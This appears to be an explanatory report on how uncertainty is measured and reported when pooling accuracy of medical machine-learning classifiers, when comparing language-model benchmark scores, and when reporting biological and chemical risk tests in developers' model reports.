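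How many studies a review has to leave out depends on which metric it pools. Danilov, Agrba and colleagues (2025), in *Radiomics and Machine Learning in Diagnostics of Glial Brain Tumors*, could obtain accuracy for 36 of 42 papers, but sensitivity and specificity for only 20. Even accuracy is often missing. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *The application of machine learning techniques in posttraumatic stress disorder*, pooled the accuracy of 31 studies and excluded 52 others that used machine learning to identify the disorder but did not report accuracy.

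The losses would be larger if reviewers did not rebuild missing counts. Most of the studies reviewed in *Machine learning-based methods in diagnosing cardiac amyloidosis* lacked the table of counts, so the reviewers multiplied sensitivity by the number of ill patients to get the true positives, and specificity by the number of healthy patients to get the true negatives. This works only if a study reports the size of both groups. For its main analysis, *Artificial Intelligence for Diagnosis of Temporomandibular and Cranio-Cervico-Mandibular Musculoskeletal Disorders* requires studies to report both group sizes as well as sensitivity and specificity, so that only one set of whole-number counts fits.

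*Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Prostate Cancer Biochemical Recurrence* uses a riskier method. For some studies, the reviewers used software to read values off a published ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. They then took the point with the best combination of sensitivity and specificity. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results tends to make the classifier look more accurate than it is, because chance partly determines which point looks best.

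### Stress detection and the meaning of I²

A review can pool many estimates and still provide little information about any single classifier. *Performance of artificial intelligence models for monitoring psychological stress* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 17 estimates from 8 studies of systems that detect stress without touching the person, for example from the pulse visible in a video of the face. The pooled accuracy was 81.3%, with a 95% interval from 68.4% to 91.5%, and I², the usual measure of heterogeneity, was 99.2%.

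I² is the percentage of the variation between results that comes from real differences rather than from chance. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane reviewers, give the formula:

I² = t² / (t² + s²) × 100%

In this formula, *s*² is the typical variance due to chance within a study. An I² of 99.2% therefore means that chance within studies explains less than 1% of the variation. Differences between studies accounted for 95.6% of the variation, and differences between estimates within the same study accounted for 3.7%.

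The handbook chapter's rough guide classes an I² of 75% to 100% as considerable heterogeneity, but the chapter warns that such thresholds can mislead. I² is a proportion, so it doesn't measure how far apart the studies are. If true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, I² is 50% when the typical standard error is also 5 points, and 99% when larger tests reduce that error to half a point. Similarly, *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* notes that with an I² of 90%, treatments could all be beneficial or could range from beneficial to harmful.

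The stress review's I² is probably somewhat too high. Its 13,910 test items were units such as video segments, and no study in the review had more than 120 participants, so the items came from at most 960 people. If the analysis treated the items as independent, its standard errors are too small, and it has counted some chance variation as real differences between studies. Correcting this would not change the conclusion, because even a design effect of 10 would lower I² only to about 92%.

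A low I² from a handful of studies is weak evidence of agreement. Wu and colleagues state in their abstract that they found no significant heterogeneity. That finding applies to the five studies that reported results for both training and validation data. A test on five studies can easily miss real differences. Among the studies that reported results for only one of the two, I² was 73% for sensitivity and 96% for specificity, even after the reviewers had removed those at high risk of bias.

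### The prediction interval

The pooled interval of 68.4% to 91.5% is for the average accuracy across studies. With enough studies, it would narrow even if their results were far apart. For example, Wang and colleagues' overall interval runs from 88% to 91%, while the accuracies in their 31 studies range from 69% to 99%.

A reader who wants to know what accuracy to expect in a new, similar study needs a prediction interval. Deeks and colleagues calculate it as:

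M ± q √( t² + SE² )

*M* is the pooled figure, SE is its standard error, and *q* is a multiplier from Student's t distribution that depends on the number of studies (2.36 for eight studies). The new term, *t*², does not shrink as the number of studies grows.

Han and colleagues give no prediction interval, but a reader can estimate one. When *k* studies have nearly equal weights and *t*² is much larger than *s*², the variance of the pooled figure is about *t*²/*k*. The prediction interval is then about √(*k* + 1) times as wide as the confidence interval, or three times as wide for eight studies. Calculated on the transformed scale that the reviewers used for pooling, the prediction interval runs from about 40% to 100%. It therefore includes accuracies below the 50% expected from random guessing between two equally common categories. The estimate is rough, since prediction intervals assume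 normally distributed true results and can be much too wide or too narrow when studies are few.

### When differences between studies outweigh chance

If real differences between studies are this large, the studies' own confidence intervals hardly affect the pooled result. In the table of invented studies, increasing study E from 50 patients to 2,000 moves the pooled accuracy by almost 9 points when *t* is zero, but by only 1.5 points when *t* is 8 points. In the second case, *t*² makes up most of every study's variance, so the weights are almost equal.

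In an extreme case from Wang and colleagues' review, three studies detected post-traumatic stress disorder from text, with 275, 300 and 154,118 people. A recalculation from the published accuracies and sample sizes gives them weights of 33%, 33% and 34%. The largest study includes 73% of all the people in the review, but it has almost the same weight in its group as the study of 275. Near-equal weighting is reasonable if each study represents a different setting, but it also gives small, weak studies a large influence. Deeks and colleagues warn that this worsens the bias when small studies report systematically better results than large ones.

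Missing intervals therefore affect the pooled average less than one might first expect from the formula, at least where heterogeneity is high. Reviewers still need the standard errors to tell whether heterogeneity is high, because they cannot estimate *t*² without knowing how much variation chance would produce. To explain the heterogeneity, they then need information about how the studies were done.

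In the stress review, the source of the correct labels is the best candidate explanation for the variation in accuracy between studies. Pooled accuracy was 91.2% in studies where researchers labelled people as stressed whenever they were doing a stressful task, such as mental arithmetic, and 68.5% in studies where they used questionnaires about how people felt. The remaining variance between studies was 0.021 on the transformed scale when the model included the label source, and between 0.043 and 0.062 when it included other characteristics, such as the type of sensor. Han and colleagues suggest that the task-based systems may partly recognise the phase of the experiment instead of stress.

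This finding is tentative because the reviewers tested five characteristics on eight studies or fewer, and the p-value for label source, 0.018, would not be significant after a simple correction for five tests. Deeks and colleagues advise against such regressions with fewer than ten studies. Still, the explanation is plausible, and readers could not have guessed it from the confidence intervals in the original papers.

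### Pooled intervals above 100%

For the three text studies, Wang and colleagues report a pooled accuracy of 0.87 with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 1.02. For two studies that used biomedical data, the interval is 0.68 to 1.07. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, but the method can produce upper limits above 1 because, like the Wald interval, it adds and subtracts an equal margin on the proportion scale.

The usual remedy is to pool on another scale. The logit transformation replaces an accuracy *p* with ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, and the analyst then converts the pooled result back. *Efficacy of 8-week daclatasvir-sofosbuvir regimen in chronic hepatitis C*, a review of cure rates, explains that this keeps the interval's limits between 0 and 1. Applied to the three text studies, it gives a pooled accuracy of 92% with an interval from 51% to 99%. Cutting the original interval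 off at 100% would have left the lower limit 22 points higher and hidden most of the problem. Danilov and colleagues used the logit scale for two studies of one tumour mutation and obtained an interval from 7% to 100%, which shows how little two studies can establish.

Pooling untransformed accuracies also distorts the weights. The estimated variance shrinks near 100%, so of two studies with 100 patients each, one that scores 95% looks more precise than one that scores 90%. With *t* at zero, it would get almost twice the weight, even if luck explained the higher score. This link between score and apparent precision may also explain why Wang and colleagues' correction for unpublished studies raised the pooled accuracy from 89% to 95%, when such corrections usually lower it.

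Han and colleagues used the Freeman–Tukey double arcsine transformation, which *Double arcsine transform not appropriate for meta-analysis* (2022) advises against because it can behave paradoxically. Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues (2019) demonstrate the problem on five studies in *Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman‐Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta‐analysis*. Lin and Xu (2020), in *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions*, suggest generalized linear mixed models as an alternative. Reviewers can use these models only if they have the numbers of right and wrong results, because the models work directly from those counts.

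### How common the condition is

Accuracy depends on the share of ill people in the test, as the example of studies A and B showed, so part of the heterogeneity between studies has nothing to do with the classifiers. With *π* for that share, the relation is:

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

Danilov and colleagues pooled studies that detected mutations in the ATRX gene from brain scans, and found a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 94%. If these values stay fixed, accuracy changes with the share of mutated tumours as follows.

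| Share of tumours with the mutation | Accuracy of the classifier | Accuracy of calling every tumour unmutated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 90% |
| 30% | 84% | 70% |
| 50% | 78% | 50% |

The classifier's accuracy looks highest where the classifier is least useful. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* therefore warns against accuracy figures that ignore how common the disease actually is.

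The two biomedical studies in Wang and colleagues' review had very different proportions of people with post-traumatic stress disorder. One included 150 people with the disorder and 35 without, and the other included 12 with and 261 without. Giving everyone the more common label in their study would be right for 81% of people in the first and 96% in the second, an average of 88%, which was also the pooled accuracy of the two classifiers. The comparison is rough, because the people in the final tests may have been a differently mixed part of each sample and because Wang and colleagues accepted balanced accuracy, the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, from some studies. But the pooled figure alone gives no reason to think that the classifiers had learned anything useful.

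An interval around each accuracy would not have revealed this. Suppose again that a classifier is right on 92 of 100 patients, 20 of whom are ill. Its sensitivity is 60% if all eight errors are missed cases and 100% if all eight are false alarms, but its accuracy and the interval around it, 85.0% to 95.9%, are the same either way.

The confusion matrix is more useful than an accuracy with an interval, because its four counts distinguish the two cases and also let a reader calculate the interval. Later reviewers can also use it to improve on a poor analysis. Lowering the threshold for calling someone ill raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so statisticians recommend hierarchical models that pool the two together. Hillier, Scandrett and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and clinical effectiveness of risk prediction tools for pressure injury occurrence*, found that only two of 15 reviews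 that pooled the accuracy of tools for predicting bedsores had used such a model.

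## Language-model benchmarks: question sampling and repeated runs

Clinical studies are hard to pool partly because each one has its own patients. Developers of language models, by contrast, mostly test on the same public benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Shared questions make paired comparisons possible, but some people leave intervals out because nobody draws a new sample of questions for each test. A language model may also answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

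### How often benchmark papers and launch tables give intervals

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The share with confidence intervals is probably lower, because the 16% includes papers with only a significance test or a standard deviation. The 16% is also approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately.

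Benchmarks for agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, have the same gap. In *FLYAOC*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) name five influential ones (SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld) whose papers give point estimates without intervals or significance tests. They attribute this to the cost of running agents, which is a good reason to skip repeated runs. However, an interval that reflects the choice of tasks can be calculated from a single run. Zhang and colleagues calculated such intervals for their own benchmark, in which agents collect published facts about 100 fruit-fly genes, by resampling the genes in stored results. They point out that these intervals do not cover variation between runs.

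Developers also publish a table of scores when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of September 2026, has about 40 rows of scores without standard errors or intervals. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% and the five other models in the row scored between 92.6% and 95.3%. The test has 198 questions, according to Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*. With that many questions, the Wilson interval for Astra's score runs from 92.3% to 98.0% and contains every other score in the row.

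A paired interval could be narrower, but readers cannot calculate it without the question-by-question results. Astra leads the runner-up, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, by 0.7 points, or less than one and a half questions. With one run per model, the paired formula gives an interval that includes zero whenever the lead is fewer than four questions, even if the stronger model got every question right that the weaker one did.

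OpenAI notes under its tables that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result among several settings for how much the model reasons. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If four settings were equally good and run-to-run variation gave each score a standard error of 1 point, the highest would average about 1 point above the true value.

Anthropic's tables include some measures of uncertainty. Vellum, a software company that reviewed the launch table of Claude Fable 5.1, gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model for Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work on a computer. When Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026, press reports mostly gave scores without margins of error. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test of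 business tasks, by 53.9% to 51.4%, with no margin for either. IT之家's *全球最强 AI 模型*, a Chinese news report, gives one interval, for a rating of how well models build interactive 3D scenes, and none for its accuracy figures. Fable 5.2's rating was 1,271, with a 95% interval from 1,246 to 1,297 that did not overlap with any other model's.

Some companies that run their own benchmarks report margins of error. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives Fable 5 a score of 65.5% ± 6.2 on software tasks. The next four models score between 40.8% and 45.3%, with margins of 6.3 to 6.5 points. If these are 95% margins, they show that the 20-point lead is real and that the order of the other four is uncertain.

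### Two sources of chance in one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to calculate such margins for language models. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions, which he calls the super-population. The score on question *i* then has two parts:

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the average score that the model would get on this question over endless repetitions, and *ε*ᵢ is the luck of one particular answer. Write *V* for the variance of *x* between questions and *W* for the average variance of *ε*, the variation between runs. With *n* independent questions, the variance of the benchmark score is:

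(V + W) / n

For answers that are either right or wrong, *V* + *W* equals p(1 − p), so the standard error for one run of n questions is the familiar √(p(1 − p)/n). One run is therefore enough to calculate *V* + *W*, but not *V* and *W* separately.

Two hypothetical models, each with an accuracy of 83%, illustrate the difference between *V* and *W*. The first always solves the same 83% of the questions and fails the rest, so *W* is zero. The second has an 83% chance of success on every question, so *V* is zero. Their standard errors on a single run are identical, but the first model would succeed four times in a row on 83% of tasks and the second on only 47%. Some agent benchmarks now measure this consistency directly. A Princeton comment to NIST, based on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, argues for the same reason that accuracy alone is insufficient.

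The share of variance that lies between tasks can differ considerably between models, as OpenAI's launch figures for SRE-Bench show. In this benchmark, models work out the logic of a program without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four, so it failed all four attempts on 31% of the tasks. If each task has a fixed chance of success and the attempts are independent, these figures imply that at most a third of the variance in Astra's single attempts lies between tasks, compared with more than half for Sol.

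### What repeated runs can and cannot reduce

If the model answers every question *K* times and the analyst averages the results for each question, the variance becomes:

(V + W/K) / n

More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, the model's probability of answering correctly is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions, so *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. Compared with a single run, two runs reduce the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. The reduction approaches two thirds as the number of runs increases.

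As in the first section, repeated answers to one question must not count as extra questions. *scBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that analyse gene activity in single cells, therefore averages the three runs of each of its 394 tasks and calculates the confidence interval from the 394 averages.

Miller warns against trying to reduce variance by setting a language model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. At zero, it always picks the most probable word, and *W* should disappear. But the model now always gets right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. In a true/false version of Miller's example, *V* triples from 1/12 to 1/4. One run at the original temperature also has a total variance of 1/4, so the change doesn't lower the total, and all the variance is now between questions,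 where repeated runs can't reduce it. Using zero temperature can also change the score itself. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly across questions from one third to 1, its accuracy is 67% at the original temperature and 75% at zero.

For some multiple-choice tests, a better method is to score each question by the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. This removes *W* without changing the model's behaviour, but it works only if the model answers without first writing out its reasoning.

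### Clustered questions

Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, which add the products of the deviations within each group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions *i* and *j* from the same cluster, and *s̄* is the overall score. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole passage, most products are positive and the standard error grows. When every cluster has *m* questions, there are n(m − 1) such pairs, and their average product is the variance of the scores times the correlation *r* between questions in the same cluster. The formula then reduces to the design effect from the first section, here written 1 + (m − 1)r.

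Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last three columns follow from his ratios.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE / simple SE | Design effect | Implied r | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
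| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 | about 2,900 |

The *r* for DROP and RACE-H is rough because it assumes clusters of equal size. DROP, the largest benchmark, provides much less information than RACE-H, which has about a third as many questions. Translating the MGSM problems into more languages could never raise the equivalent number above about 890 (250 divided by *r*), while adding 250 new problems in the same ten languages would double it to about 1,410.

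Even developers who publish intervals can miss this. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gave simple intervals for many benchmarks, but Miller considers the ones for reading comprehension too narrow. Others were probably too wide, because Meta applied the formula for right-or-wrong answers to tests that give partial credit, where scores vary less.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

The paired formula used so far requires right-or-wrong answers. Miller's version also works for partial credit and averaged runs. The analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's on every question and calculates the standard error of these differences. A reader without the individual scores can get the same result from the two published standard errors and the correlation *c* between the models' scores:

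SE(gap) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2c × SE₁ × SE₂ )

Miller therefore asks developers to publish the correlation. With *c* at 0.5 and equal standard errors, pairing halves the variance of the gap.

In his fictional example, a model called Galleon beats another called Dreadnought by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark of 5,000 questions. It loses by 3.1 points on 164 programming tasks and by 2.7 points on the 2,500 questions of MGSM. Only the mathematics gap has an interval that excludes zero (1.2 to 3.8 points), even though the other two gaps are larger. The programming test has too few tasks, and the MGSM questions are clustered, which widens the interval.

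The same formula applies to the launch scores of November 2026. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, against 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. If both standard errors are about 4 points, as in the earlier table for Fable 5.1, the interval for this 6.5-point gap excludes zero only when *c* is above about 0.66. Neither score came with a correlation, so readers cannot check whether this condition holds. OpenAI had reported 64.6% for Astra in September, and the 3.5-point difference from the November score could come from variation between runs or from a different test set-up.

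### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Miller's formulas answer a question about the super-population. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication numbered AI 800-3, distinguish this question from a narrower one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected accuracy on the fixed questions of one benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its expected accuracy on all the questions that could have been in the benchmark. The point estimate is usually about the same for both, but the uncertainty differs. In the notation used above, the standard errors for *K* runs are:

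benchmark accuracy: √( W / (nK) )

generalized accuracy: √( (V + W/K) / n )

With enough runs, the first approaches zero. The second cannot fall below √(V/n) without more questions.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on the benchmarks GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares the methods on GPQA Diamond. The simple interval, based on the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, was valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes variation between questions even though the benchmark's questions are fixed. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

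One model can have a clear lead on a benchmark's own questions but an uncertain lead on questions of the same kind when each model is better on some of the questions. Suppose two models answer the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond five times each, and the first leads by 3 points. Let *W*, the average variance between runs on the same question, be 0.05 for each model, and let the true difference between the models vary across questions with a variance of 0.06. For benchmark accuracy, which covers only these 198 questions, the standard error of the gap is √(0.10 / 990), or 1.0 point. The 95% interval is 1.0 to 5.0 points, so the first model is better on these questions. For generalized accuracy, which covers all questions of the same kind, the standard error is √((0.06 + 0.02) / 198), or 2.0 points, and the interval is −0.9 to 6.9. This interval includes zero because another 198 questions might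 contain more that suit the second model.

If the first model had the same advantage on every question, the variance would be zero instead of 0.06, and the two intervals would coincide. Only variation in the gap between the models matters for the comparison, so a benchmark with very easy and very hard questions can still separate two models well.

### What a mixed model adds and assumes

Keller and colleagues also recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that estimates the ability of each language model and the difficulty of each question together. A simple version is:

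logit P(model k answers question i correctly) = βₖ + uᵢ, with uᵢ drawn from a normal distribution

Here *β*ₖ is the model's ability and *u*ᵢ is the easiness of the question, both on the logit scale. To get generalized accuracy, the analyst averages the predictions over the distribution of *u* instead of over the questions in the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, this method produced narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging the observed scores did, with similar point estimates.

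The regression also separates variation between questions from variation between runs. Models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. To make the score more precise, new questions would therefore help more on the table task, and repeated runs would help relatively more on the logic task. The estimated difficulties can also expose problems in the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, they were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned.

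Some statisticians think evaluators should have started with generalized linear models. The talk *Measuring LLM Effectiveness* calls Miller's paper "not wrong statistically, but very myopic" and argues that these models already solve nearly all variations of the problem. The tidyverse documentation for vitals, a package for testing language models, likewise suggests mixed models when each question has several runs.

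The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. The simple version above makes the strong assumption that a question that is harder for one model is harder for all of them by the same amount on the logit scale. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how much results can depend on this assumption. Scientists judged individual criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of research papers, and the mixed model included a single *u*ᵢ for each paper. A paired comparison of papers gave a p-value of 0.046 for the difference in correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2, while the mixed model gave one below 0.001.

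The analysts attribute the stronger result to greater statistical power. But it could also arise because their model assumes the human's advantage is the same in every paper. If the advantage varies, the model omits the same component that separates generalized from benchmark accuracy in the GPQA example, and its p-value is too small. Adding a term to the model would let the advantage vary. NIST claims the gain in precision only for well-specified models, and notes that the method offers some ways to check the assumptions.

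### Does a fixed benchmark need an error bar?

If a benchmark's questions never change and a model's output is fully repeatable, a second run would give exactly the same score, leaving no chance variation for a confidence interval to describe. Claims about those questions alone therefore need no interval, for example that a model answered 190 of the 198 questions correctly, or six more than another model. Likewise, a company needs no interval if it cares only whether a model passes its own 500 acceptance tests.

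Launch announcements usually make broader claims. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra the best model for software engineering to date, which covers work that isn't in any benchmark. The argument fails for such claims, even if the models' output is perfectly repeatable. If one model solves 20 questions of GPQA Diamond that another misses, and misses 14 that the other solves, it leads by 3.0 points on the benchmark, but the 95% interval for its lead on similar questions runs from −2.7 to 8.8 points.

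Fully repeatable output is also rare. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, lists several sources of variation: the random choice of words, small differences in hardware calculations, changes in an agent's environment, and the scoring procedure. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the randomness in word choice.

A stronger argument for reporting bare scores is that an interval for generalized accuracy assumes a random sample, and benchmark questions seldom are one. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Without random sampling, the interval describes a hypothetical population, and the benchmark's questions may differ systematically from the ones that matter. For example, Bean and colleagues note that AIME, a mathematics competition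 without calculators, uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a score on its problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

Memorization has a similar effect. If a model has seen the questions during training, its accuracy on the benchmark is high but overstates its accuracy on new questions. This probably happens with GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, because models scored significantly lower on newly written problems of the same type.

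These are reasons to doubt the point estimate as well as the interval, so they do not justify publishing the score without an interval. They do mean the interval usually understates the uncertainty of a broad claim, because it covers only the variation from sampling similar questions. A reader has to judge separately how similar the benchmark is to the work the claim is about.

### A worked case with 37 questions

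Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, measured both kinds of chance on a small benchmark adapted from a detective board game. The player reads an introduction, visits locations to collect clues and answers questions about the case. There are 37 questions in 11 cases. GPT-4.1, one of the models tested, also grades each answer from 0 to 3, and the overall score rewards early as well as correct solutions. The same arithmetic applies to these graded scores as to accuracy.

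Five complete runs each of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 gave a standard deviation between runs of 0.08. Scores on the 37 individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.89, so the standard error from the choice of questions is 0.89 / √37, or 0.15. Adding the variances gives a total standard error of √(0.15² + 0.08²), or 0.17, for a single run. About three quarters of the variance comes from the questions. The total is slightly too high if the 0.89 already includes some variation between runs, as it would if it was calculated from single-run scores.

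With these figures, a reader can compare ways of spending the same effort. The last two designs in the table need equally many answers.

| Design | Standard error for these questions | Standard error for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 37 questions, 1 run | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 37 questions, 5 runs | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 185 questions, 1 run | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Five runs make the score on the existing questions twice as precise but barely improve the estimate for new ones. Writing 148 more questions would be far more work than running the benchmark four more times, which may be why repeated runs are more common.

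The two measures can also support different conclusions about real models. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.66 in one run, and GPT-4.1 averaged 1.45 over five. If Opus 4 varies as much between runs as the two OpenAI models did, the interval for the 0.21 gap on these 37 questions is 0.04 to 0.38, so Opus 4 did better on them. For similar detective questions in general, the interval is −0.12 to 0.54, which includes zero. This assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' question scores, and the correlation would have to exceed 0.9 for the interval to exclude zero. GPT-5, at 2.10, is clearly ahead of GPT-4.1 on both measures.

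The standard error of 0.15 was calculated as if the 37 questions were independent, but questions about the same case share a story and clues. With 3.4 questions per case and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 1.7 and the standard error 0.19. Leelawat and Griffin do not report the correlation, but it is unlikely to be zero. They found that both OpenAI models did worse relative to human players on longer cases, and a case's length affects all of its questions.

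Comparing the models with people adds a third sample, of only five students who played the game. The best estimate puts GPT-4.1 at the 53rd percentile of human performance. Resampling only the runs gives a 95% interval from the 45th to the 61st percentile, resampling only the questions gives the 34th to the 71st, and resampling only the players gives the 1st to the 82nd. Resampling all three gives an interval from 0 to the 91st percentile, so the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether GPT-4.1 is better than a typical student. The estimate for GPT-5 is more informative, at the 98th percentile with an interval from the 86th to the 100th.

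## Biological and chemical risk tests in developers' model reports

Launch scores mostly influence which model customers choose, but developers also run tests to help them decide how safely a model can be released. They publish the results in model reports, also called system cards or model cards. Some of these tests measure whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Most of those consist of questions about laboratory work, which human experts have often answered as well for comparison. The leading developers voluntarily committed to this testing, and the European code of practice for AI now also covers it.

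Developers use the scores to help judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and "Critical" means that it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic uses a similar pair, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. When it releases a model that it treats as having CB-1 capabilities, it adds extra safeguards, including classifiers that screen conversations in real time and controls on who may be exempted from this screening.

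These tests are better at ruling out a capability than at proving it. A model that fails fairly easy questions about laboratory work probably can't guide a novice through that work, but one that passes may still be of little practical help. The upper end of the confidence interval therefore matters most. If a model scores below a threshold but the interval extends above that threshold, the test has not ruled out the capability.

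Both companies have responded to such doubts with caution. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reports that the company treated the product as High without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company applied stricter safeguards because its tests could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Under this policy, greater uncertainty should lead to stricter safeguards, so leaving out a confidence interval can make a model look safer than the test has shown.

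### The STREAM reporting standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what a model report should disclose about these tests. They drafted it with advice from 23 outside experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

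The criterion on uncertainty has two levels. At minimum, the developer must publish an appropriate measure of statistical uncertainty with the main result, such as a confidence interval or the standard error of the mean, and must state the confidence level of any interval. For full credit, the developer must also state how many runs of each model the result is based on, and give the uncertainty in the text, a table or a clearly labelled graph. Developers may choose the measure, but McCaslin and colleagues encourage them to explain an unusual choice.

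Readers need to know the confidence level because error bars on a chart can show one standard error or a 95% interval, which is about twice as wide. They also need to know the number of runs, especially when a developer reports the highest score, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for dangerous capabilities, where a single harmful answer may be enough. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, the best of three runs will average about 7 points above the mean, and the best of eight about 11.

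However, the criterion does not require developers to state which source of chance the interval covers. In the standard's own example, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Variation between runs alone gives a margin of 5.1 points (1.96 × 8.2 / √10), almost the same as the example's 5.2. A developer who copied the example would get full credit for an interval around benchmark accuracy, but a safety decision depends on generalized accuracy, and an interval around that must also account for the choice of questions.

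Two other criteria partly make up for this. One requires a report to state the number of questions, so that a reader can calculate a simple confidence interval. The other requires it to state the answer format and, for full credit, explain any departure from the scoring that the test's designers recommend. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a thorough report can meet its criteria even if the test itself is poor.

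### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard, and the researchers chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. For most tests, two analysts independently rated each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, but only one analyst made the initial ratings for Google's report. All three researchers then discussed the ratings, settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote and sent the results to the companies for comment.

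Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, and Reed and colleagues count 23 in their summary. Of these, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report for some test, and eight were met fully. No report came close to meeting all 16 for a single test. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

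All three developers used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. Only Google's report gave labelled confidence intervals for it, even though that report met the fewest criteria overall. It left out the human experts' scores, so readers had no human result to compare with the model's. The other two reports included those scores, but without labelled intervals, readers could not tell how precise the model's score was.

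The ratings involve judgement, and all three researchers had helped write the standard. The finding about intervals is more reliable than the totals, because anyone can check whether a report contains a labelled interval. The study covers three reports from one season, so it cannot establish how the industry reports its tests.

### One virology test in two formats

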